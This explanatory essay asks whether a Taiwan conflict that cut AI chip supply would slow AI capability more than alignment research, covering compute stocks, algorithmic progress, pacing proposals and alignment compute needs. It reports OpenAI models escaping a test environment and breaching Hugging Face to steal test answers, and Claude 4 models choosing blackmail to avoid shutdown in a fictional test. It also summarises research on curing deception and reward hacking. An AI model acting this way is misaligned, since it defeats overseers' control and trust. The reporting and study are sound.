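# Whether a Hardware-Driven AI Slowdown Would Buy Time for Alignment Research

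## The claim that a chip shortage would help alignment

Nearly all of the chips that train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence come from Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its own. A war over the island, or a blockade, could cut off the supply of these chips to AI companies, which would slow AI progress. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI see a possible benefit in this, because researchers would have more time to work on making AI safe before much more capable systems arrived. A person can believe this without wanting a war.

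Compute means chips running for a length of time, which companies use to train, test and run AI models. The compute stock is the chips already installed in data centres, and the chip flow is the new chips that arrive each month. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable models. Capability research makes models more capable, through large training runs and smaller experiments that improve methods. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do.

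The fear is that capability research will outpace alignment research, and a lab will train a system before anyone knows how to control it. A limited case came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

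### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes a fairly careful case for the first half of the claim, that a chip shortage would slow AI. Its main point is that most AI forecasts that include a Taiwan conflict treat it as a conflict about AI, whereas China could act for older reasons, years before either government takes advanced AI seriously. The post argues that such a conflict would "almost certainly slow down progress in AI" by disrupting access to compute. When it was published, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37 percent. The post also cites two very different estimates of how long recovery would take, 20 months and about 15 years.

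Discussions of a chip shortage usually give one brief reason why delay would help safety, which is that longer timelines leave more time for safety work. They give more space to the doubts. One is that government leaders might recognise the importance of AI during a war over Taiwan. In that case, *Taiwan war timelines* expects attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret state projects and "little room for safety research". Another is that once other countries had rebuilt the supply chain, China might hold a larger share of the world's advanced chips than before, and a closer race could lead to more corner-cutting. The post is less sure of this, since China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips.

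A war that disrupted the chip supply could also speed up AI development by increasing military spending. In a play-money prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, traders bet on whether the damage to the chip industry would outweigh the boost from a huge military research effort. One trader thought the war would be too short for the research to make up for the damage. This is opinion, and another trader pointed out that the bet couldn't be settled because nobody could observe what would have happened without the war.

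A second forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), assumes that an invasion would leave each country with only its domestic chips, and that these would come to a tenth or less of the former world market. New compute would then reach American AI companies 12 to 18 times more slowly. But the US government might respond by giving the leading lab its rivals' chips, which in this model multiplies that lab's compute by 2.5. The inputs are rough guesses, but pooling existing chips requires no new deliveries, so the leading project could speed up for a while during a shortage, a possibility that the simple version of the claim overlooks.

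### Taiwan's place in the chip supply

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design. It has 72.5 percent of the whole contract chipmaking market, which includes older and simpler chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share is higher for advanced chips. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that TSMC makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips used in AI, and the research group Epoch AI puts its share of advanced fabrication at about 90 percent.

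A frontier AI chip needs three main inputs: logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. TSMC has the vast majority of capacity for logic dies and essentially controls the packaging, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Losing Taiwan would therefore remove most of the world's supply of logic dies and packaging.

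Packaging is an often overlooked limit on the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. On those numbers, a spare logic factory outside Taiwan would have done little for AI by itself, because there was little packaging and memory capacity left to turn its dies into AI chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explained in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that TSMC's Arizona plant began making advanced chips that year but had to send them back to Taiwan for packaging. They thought it unlikely that the United States would become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They also worried that this dependence gives Beijing a reason to act early, while cutting off the chips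 would still hurt American AI.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, including packaging plants, which brings the planned total to $265 billion. He said the timetable would depend on the market. TSMC is also building 13 advanced factories in Taiwan. Wei said that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts".

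Supply was already tight in 2026 without any war. Wei told reporters in June that customers wanted more than TSMC could make, that restrictions were "everywhere", and that the machines for making advanced chips were also short (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). The logic dies had also become scarce by then. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis expected the effective load on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, among its most advanced, to pass 100 percent of capacity in the second half of the year, and saw no way for the company to meet demand in full for at least two years. AI took just under 60 percent of those lines' output, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. In October, TSMC forecast that supply would be even tighter in 2027 (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* [TSMC sees "no sign at all" of slowing chip demand],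 2026).

The chip industry has no idle leading-edge factories that could make up part of the lost production, so most of what Taiwan stopped making would not be replaced.

### From lost chips to safer AI

The argument has four links, and each rests on the one before.

1. Fewer new chips reach the labs. The flow falls first and the stock keeps running. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, so units already past that stage might keep arriving for two months or so, unless a blockade held them at the port.
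2. Capability gains slow down. Labs had planned larger training runs and more experiments on chips that now do not come. Progress would not stop, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, and they can look for those on the chips they have.
3. Alignment research carries on at something close to its old speed. This assumes that the researchers keep their jobs, their funding and enough compute to run their experiments.
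4. AI reaches each level of capability later than it would have, and by then people know more about how to make a system of that level safe.

The third link is the one that discussions of a Taiwan war mostly skip. Whether a shortage would delay AI is a much easier question than whether it would delay AI by more than it delays alignment research, and only the second kind of delay is worth anything. What counts is how much researchers know on the day a dangerous capability arrives, whatever the calendar says. Suppose that alignment researchers solve two problems a year and that the dangerous level is four years off. Now let a shortage halve the speed of everything:

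- No shortage: 4 years × 2 problems a year = 8 problems solved when the dangerous level arrives.
- Shortage: 8 years × 1 problem a year = 8 problems solved when the dangerous level arrives.

Suppose that without a shortage, dangerous AI would arrive in four years, and researchers would have solved 8 alignment problems by then. A shortage that halved the speed of both capability progress and alignment research would delay dangerous AI by four years, but researchers would still have solved only 8 problems when it arrived. The world would be no safer, although people would have had four more years of ordinary life. More generally, if the shortage multiplies the speed of capability progress by *c* and the speed of alignment research by *s*, it multiplies the alignment knowledge available when dangerous AI arrives by *s*/*c*. If capability progress fell to half its speed and alignment research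 to three quarters, researchers would have solved 12 problems. If alignment research instead fell to a quarter of its speed, they would have solved 4, and the shortage would have done harm despite the four-year delay.

This toy model treats alignment problems as interchangeable and both speeds as constant. It also assumes that researchers can solve the problems using weaker AI systems than the ones that will eventually matter. A shortage that delayed new systems would also delay researchers' chance to study them. The ratio is still the right quantity to track, because it replaces a vague hope for extra time with two quantities that can be estimated from evidence.

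### A shortage compared with deliberate pacing

People who want more time for safety have mostly asked for pacing, a deliberate, governed slowdown of frontier AI, rather than a shortage. The term became common largely through "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the full text and counted 1,224 signatures. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did people who lead alignment teams and people who train the large models. One tally against LinkedIn headcounts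 put the signatories at about 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, though they were unusually senior. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories make a modest request. They want the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". The signatories think that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", which it could use to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI development more closely.

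AI labs turn to government because each is unwilling to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but any lab that slows down while the others do not loses ground. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "need" to slow development had come up in talks with White House officials.

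A supply shock would avoid part of this problem because nobody has to agree to it, which is probably the best argument for the claim. A lab that doesn't trust its rivals' promises can still see that they can't buy chips either. But a shock would affect companies differently depending on where their chips come from, and *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwanese production.

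In other respects a shortage is a poor substitute for pacing. Pacing would need some way to verify that every company was keeping to the agreed speed, and governments could relax or tighten the limit as safety work turned up good or bad news. A shortage would begin with a military crisis and end when factories reopened, regardless of what anyone had learned in between. Pacing also gives the delay a purpose, although critics doubt the purposes proposed so far. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that security measures and oversight would do little against a self-improving superintelligence. His objection concerns how governments and labs would use a delay they had created deliberately, whereas nobody would have created a shortage to gain time.

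The chip shortage of 2026 did not ease competition among AI companies. TSMC could not fill its orders all year, yet in mid-2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down. This is weak evidence about a wartime shortage, because chip supply in 2026 was still growing, though not enough to meet demand, while a war would shrink it. But the same companies would still be competing in a deeper shortage, and each would decide for itself how many of its remaining chips to give to alignment research.

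## How long a chip shortage would delay stronger AI

A cut in deliveries stops the compute stock from growing, but the stock shrinks only slowly, as chips fail. A lab with a million chips the day before an invasion would still have nearly all of them a year later.

Losing growth in computing power would still set frontier labs back, because theirs has been growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so by December two thirds of it was less than a year old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold per quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

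### A stock that stops growing

Suppose a lab's compute stock doubles every six months, roughly OpenAI's recent pace, and then deliveries stop completely. The last column also assumes that 10 percent of chips fail each year, which is a guess.

| Months after the cut | Deliveries continue | Deliveries stop | Deliveries stop, chips fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 95 |
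| 12 | 400 | 100 | 90 |
| 24 | 1,600 | 100 | 81 |

After a year, the lab has lost a tenth of its chips to failures, but it has less than a quarter of the capacity it had planned for by then. In total chip-hours, it gets nearly half the computing it had planned for the first year and less than an eighth of what it had planned for the second.

If deliveries resume after 12 months and the lab's compute stock goes back to doubling every six months, the stock reaches each size a year late. An outage therefore delays compute growth by about as long as it lasts. Chip failures during the outage add little to the delay, since a lab growing at that speed replaces a lost tenth of its chips in under a month.

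The stock of working chips would also keep growing for a while after the cut, because companies have bought many chips that they have not yet switched on. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Switching on the rest would have increased the working stock by a quarter in the first case and by two thirds in the second. The increase would probably have been closer to a quarter, since the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time during 2025 from about three months to a few weeks.

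Chip deliveries also would not stop completely. If the world's stock was about to triple and a tenth of the planned chips still arrived, they would add 20 percent to the stock instead of 200 percent, which is more than enough to replace the chips assumed to fail. But dies made in Arizona have had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, so even that tenth might not arrive at first.

### How long Taiwan's output would be missing

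*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives estimates of 20 months and 15 years, which differ so much partly because they measure different things. The shorter one is the time other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. The post repeats this estimate without its assumptions, but 20 months is much shorter than the five to seven years that TSMC's chief executive gives for bringing a new process into volume production. The estimate is plausible only for firms such as Samsung and Intel that already have advanced processes and working factories, and it is more plausible as the time needed to match TSMC's technology than its output.

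The 15-year figure refers to the output of the whole microprocessor industry, which would fall to its early-2000s level. It is based on a scenario in which a war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's chip industry, replacing it costs trillions of dollars, and engineers elsewhere have to relearn what TSMC's staff know. It also predates TSMC's production in Arizona. *Taiwan war timelines* notes that much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies with a small number of people, so lost know-how is a real obstacle. Supply is another, because Samsung and Intel also depend on Taiwanese materials.

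For AI chips, 15 years looks too long. AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for the remaining advanced capacity, although this would help them less than it would have in 2025 because AI already takes more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre output. The industry would also have to rebuild packaging capacity. If Taiwan's factories were gone, a few years of severe shortage seems a reasonable central guess, with some chance of a much longer one.

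The factories might survive, however. *Taiwan war timelines* raises the possibility that Taiwanese production becomes part of the negotiations, either in a peace deal or in a settlement that China forces through a blockade without invading. Deliveries could then resume within months. The length of the outage therefore probably depends more on the form of the conflict than on how long it takes to rebuild factories.

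### Taking chips from other users

A frontier lab can get more chips even if the world's total stops growing, as long as other users give up some of theirs. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

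Labs already rent one another's chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. By May, GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were the main cause.

The labs can gain only so much compute from these purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If their stock grew fourfold in 2026 while the world's tripled, they would have 20 to 27 percent by the end of the year. If the world's stock then stopped growing, raising their share to half would give them a one-time gain equal to five to eight months of normal growth. Reaching 80 percent, which is implausible, would give them nine to twelve months' worth.

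The two richest AI developers might stay close to schedule through most of a year-long chip outage by installing chips they had already bought and renting other people's. The five leading developers could not all do this, since together they began with almost half of the chips. A six-month blockade might hardly slow the top two, while smaller labs, universities and start-ups lost access to compute. This assumes that the leaders could still pay, cloud companies could get out of their existing contracts, and governments did not claim the chips for themselves.

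### Better methods on the same chips

A chip shortage would affect algorithmic progress less directly than any other part of AI development. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the compute, their lab can train its next model as if it had twice as many chips. But researchers need compute to test ideas, so the length of the delay depends on how fast they would keep finding such methods once their compute stopped growing.

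Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents complete with 50 percent reliability. The research group METR found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

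dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *E* is the compute researchers spend on experiments. *A* is the quality of the methods, expressed as a multiplier on training compute, so *A* × *C* is "effective" compute. The second equation gives the rate at which methods improve. In it, λ sets how strongly experiments increase that rate, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the methods get better.

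Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that methods grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when the growth rate of methods is λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Compute growth therefore counts twice, once through bigger training runs and once through better methods. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate *g*, the time horizon grows at

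γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. The authors put γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, so the time horizon grows almost as fast as compute does. Halving *g* halves the growth of the time horizon.

In a projection based on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI can then complete tasks that take people a month with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaches 80 percent reliability on them seven years later than it would have without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

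The evidence for the model is modest. The model implies that, for a fixed set of methods, time horizon against training compute should form a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. This was tested on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share methods and differ only in size. The line fit well, but the trend levelled off slightly at the top. If that levelling is real, delays get longer, and AI becomes able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the second equation makes surprisingly little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

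The slowdown in the paper is also much milder than one caused by a war. OpenAI's compute keeps growing, whereas a full cut would stop its growth. Read literally, the long-run rule implies that the time horizon would then stop growing too. In the second equation, however, methods keep improving when *E* is constant, though more and more slowly. By the paper's estimate, methods have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. With β set to 1 for simplicity, freezing compute would cut that to about 2.3-fold in the first year, and the first two years would bring as much progress as one year did before. Normally, methods and larger training runs together multiply effective compute by about 14 a year. On those figures, a lab would be about 8 months behind after one year of frozen compute and about 18 months behind after two.

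### How much of the progress comes from methods

Disclosures by the leading labs in late 2026 suggest that better methods have contributed more to AI progress than outsiders assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published data on Anthropic's models of a kind that labs rarely share. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. He credits rapid algorithmic progress for this efficiency. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. A reply there adds that the largest models may have used more operations, since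 the claim covers only "most" of the models.

A training run of 10^26 operations would use little of a frontier lab's chip capacity. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that rate, a million H100s would finish the run in about three days, and Anthropic probably had at least a million by the end of 2025. A chip shortage could not have stopped Anthropic from training those models, but it would have hindered the experiments that produced the methods. Such experiments use far more compute than final training runs. Whitfill and colleagues, in one of their checks, put training at a tenth of all research compute.

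So Kaplan's figures do not refute the time-horizon model, in which better methods come largely from compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) [Anthropic puts most of this year's Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOPs] reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better methods. He expects progress to speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI does more of the research into methods, but he also called compute an important foundation of AI research.

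In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published how well OpenAI's successive base models predict unseen text before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's chip supply did not start growing seven times as fast in February 2026, so better methods, or better use of chips it already had, must account for much of the change. Capability did not speed up to the same degree, however, and Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree about why.

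Outside estimates vary. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithmic progress makes up 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, and compute for experiments is one input to that algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's public data and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to a little under twofold a year, much less than 3.5-fold. But their runs were tiny, at most 10^19 operations, and some methods help only in large runs.

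In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) gives more weight to chips. He models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where the labour can be human or AI. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic would have added to keep its faster researchers supplied. Under his formula, a lab that keeps the same staff and chips continues at its old speed. If its research compute would otherwise have quadrupled, that is a little over half the speed it would have reached.

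These views imply quite different delays from one year without any growth in compute:

| Assumption about methods | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| They improve only in step with compute growth (long-run rule of Whitfill and colleagues) | 12 months |
| They slow down gradually (same model, first year) | 8 months |
| They keep improving 3.5-fold a year (Tadepalli's formula with constant inputs) | 6 months |
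| They keep their pace and make up 60–80% of progress (*My picture of the present in AI*) | 2½ to 5 months |
| AI researchers improve them ever faster on the same chips | Less, possibly none |

The middle of the table looks most plausible for a shortage that began today, which would mean that a year of frozen compute delays progress by about half a year. As a rough comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping capability research at 15 percent of each lab's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In the paper's example, a lab starts at 64 percent, so the cap cuts its research compute to about a quarter of what it was. The lab in the first table also falls to a quarter of its planned compute after one year without deliveries.

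### If AI speeds up its own development

The last row covers a software-only singularity, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption. In this case, AI systems do the research and find methods that make AI researchers more numerous or more capable on the same chips, and those researchers find still better methods. The time-horizon model excludes this because compute is the only input to its second equation, so more or better researchers, human or AI, have no effect. Whitfill and colleagues say the model holds only until such a process begins.

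That exclusion looked safer in 2025 than it does now. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that progress there has already doubled in speed, largely because of AI. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The dates in the time-horizon paper start from the old seven-month doubling, so they are probably too late even without a shortage. If Cotra's extrapolation were right, a cut in deliveries might come too late to matter much, since the labs would already have enough chips.

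There are reasons to expect slower progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models assume any number of researchers can work usefully at once. In real experiments, some computations must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would often repeat each other's work. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten any single experiment. A lab with fixed compute would face both this limit and a shortage of chips.

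Some methods also help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so a lab that cannot scale up gains less from new ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. He reasons that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, at roughly their current scale, so the figures include little benefit that depends on future growth in compute. He wants the companies to publish data that could settle the question.

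### Whether progress would catch up afterwards

A delay is worth less if labs make up the lost ground once chip supply returns. Critics of deliberate pauses often raise this problem, which they call overhang. If a government stopped large training runs for two years while factories kept shipping chips, labs would have a huge stock of idle chips when the ban ended and could use them to make a sudden advance in AI capabilities.

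A shortage creates no stock of unused chips, since labs run every chip they can get. It could still leave other kinds of unused potential. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how training methods would accumulate under a rule that stops labs from training better base models but not from researching how to train them. A company that later left the arrangement could grow very fast and return to something close to the original trend. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic made a similar point about such limits, saying that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

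No rule would stop labs from using what they found during a chip shortage, so they would put most new methods straight into the next model. Methods that help only at large scale would have to wait for more chips. The shortage would also push researchers to find more efficient methods, which would make the first new chips more useful when they arrived.

OpenAI may have had a rebound of this kind in 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an alternative explanation for the sevenfold speed-up in the company's data, suggesting that OpenAI failed to scale up its base models for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. A new model, released around March 2026, would then have applied two years of research at once, and later runs would have used chips the company already had. The author does not insist that this is true, only that other explanations should have to improve on it.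 If it is right, the fall in prediction error should slow once OpenAI has used up the stored ideas. It is an imperfect precedent for a war, because OpenAI's compute stock grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, whereas companies coming out of a chip shortage would have stored ideas but would still need to get the chips.

After a shortage, new factories could supply chips faster than before. Governments that had lost access to Taiwan's chips would probably pay for plants in several countries, and if Taiwan's own factories later reopened, both would be making chips. Designers would keep working during the shortage, so the first chips made afterwards would be better than those made before it. Data-centre buildings and power connections might also be ready.

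Making up lost growth in compute takes a long time. If a lab's compute would have quadrupled each year but instead stays flat for two years, the lab ends up with a sixteenth of what it had planned. If its compute then grew eightfold a year, it would need four more years to return to its planned path. Catching up in two years would require sixteenfold growth each year. Factories that take years to reach volume production are unlikely to support that, although the gap would be much smaller if a quick settlement left Taiwan's plants intact.

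In the time-horizon model, a lab that is 8 months behind after a one-year chip freeze falls further behind, towards 12 months, once deliveries resume at the old rate of growth. Its researchers improved its methods during the freeze, but this used up some of the easier ideas, which they would soon have found anyway through the many experiments they could run afterwards.

Larsen and colleagues add that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. Suppose a shortage delays a dangerous system by 18 months and a rebound then makes up six of them. The system still arrives a year late, but labs build the last models before it more quickly and have less time to study each one. Whether the delay helps on balance depends on when alignment researchers can do their most useful work.

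## How much computing power alignment research needs

How much a chip shortage would slow alignment research depends partly on how many chips the research uses. Some of it needs none, and much of the work published in 2026 used very little compute by a frontier lab's standards. But automated alignment research also needs chips to run the AI systems that do the research.

A convenient unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. A lab with a million H100s, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, gets a million chip-hours every hour.

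### Theory and small models

Mathematical and conceptual work uses the least compute. Researchers try to define what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned, prove that a training method has some property, or find the flaws in a safety plan. For example, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of those systems is trying to deceive anyone. Making or checking that argument doesn't require training a model. Compute figures for theoretical work are missing because theorists rarely have anything to report. A freeze would hurt them only where they rely on AI models to search for proofs. A proof holds for large models as well as small ones, provided that real models meet its assumptions, which is usually the hard part.

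Experiments on small open-weight models come next. Researchers choose a fault, such as flattering the user, and try to remove it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They use compute for many short training runs and for testing the model after each one.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest recent experiment of this kind, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes on a single H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. A separate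 program scored the result on three to five tests of the fault and rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents improved the scores on all ten faults. The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking and 82 percent for deception, but only 26 percent for sycophancy. Scores also improved on a further test that the agents never saw.

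The agents tried 1,601 methods in total. At half an hour each, that comes to about 800 chip-hours of training, which a lab with a million chips could supply in three seconds. A university group with one H200 could repeat all the training runs in about five weeks. These figures exclude scoring and the compute that ran the agents, but people could have run the same experiments without agents, only more slowly, so a chip freeze would not have prevented them.

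The evidence that such results carry over to larger models is encouraging but covers a narrow range. Chen and colleagues applied the winning methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, up to 14 billion parameters, and the gains held. For models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, they instead ran a new search on each one, with 12 agents working for a week. Those searches show that the search process works on larger models, but not that a method found on a 2-billion-parameter model would work on one 36 times as large.

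### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. One common technique trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's internal activity into pieces that a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice. This takes compute, first to run the model on a huge amount of text and record its activity, and then to train the second network on the recordings.

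For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on the company's open Gemma 2 models, which they estimated took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so this is around 6 × 10^22, or some 45,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is more than 50 times the training compute in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. A million-chip lab could do it in under three minutes, while a university group with eight H100s would need almost eight months.

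The project covered every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only a few layers of the one with 27 billion. Larger models have more internal activity to record, so covering every layer of a frontier model would take much more computing power. Comparable figures for the labs' own frontier models are not available.

Techniques developed on a small model often work on a large one, but the findings don't carry over as well. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model is of little use for the next, so researchers have to train a new one. A freeze could help by slowing the release of new models, which would give interpretability researchers longer to study each one before they had to start again.

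### Testing frontier models

Tests of frontier models use inference. A researcher gives the model a set of tasks, records what it does, and often pays for a second model to grade the results. Short tests cost very little. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question under 18 months later. The price of the whole 198-question exam fell from about $60 to 8 cents.

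That is the price of reaching a fixed score, but safety testers want to know the most a new model can do. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models keep improving on many tasks as people spend more on running them. A tester who stops at ten dollars a task could miss something an attacker would find at a thousand. So the cost of thorough testing can rise while the cost of any given level of performance falls.

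Rare faults are also expensive to find. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 long tasks, testers need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At ten hours per run and $4 an hour, the test would cost $1.2 million. These prices are illustrative, since published costs for long safety tests are scarce. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to grow, warning that harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably.

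A fixed stock of chips would be enough for most current testing. Each test is meant to assess a particular model, so a smaller model can't be used in place of a large one. But the amount of testing depends on how many new models appear, so a freeze in the chip supply would reduce the need for tests as well as the computing power available to run them.

### Changing how frontier models behave

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that some experiments that retrain a frontier model take surprisingly little computing power. The paper addresses a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, the model acts as an assistant in a company, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair.

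The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, on different sets of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests of this sort. They counted the training text in tokens, the pieces of words a model reads.

| Training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
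| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about the same as with 85 million |

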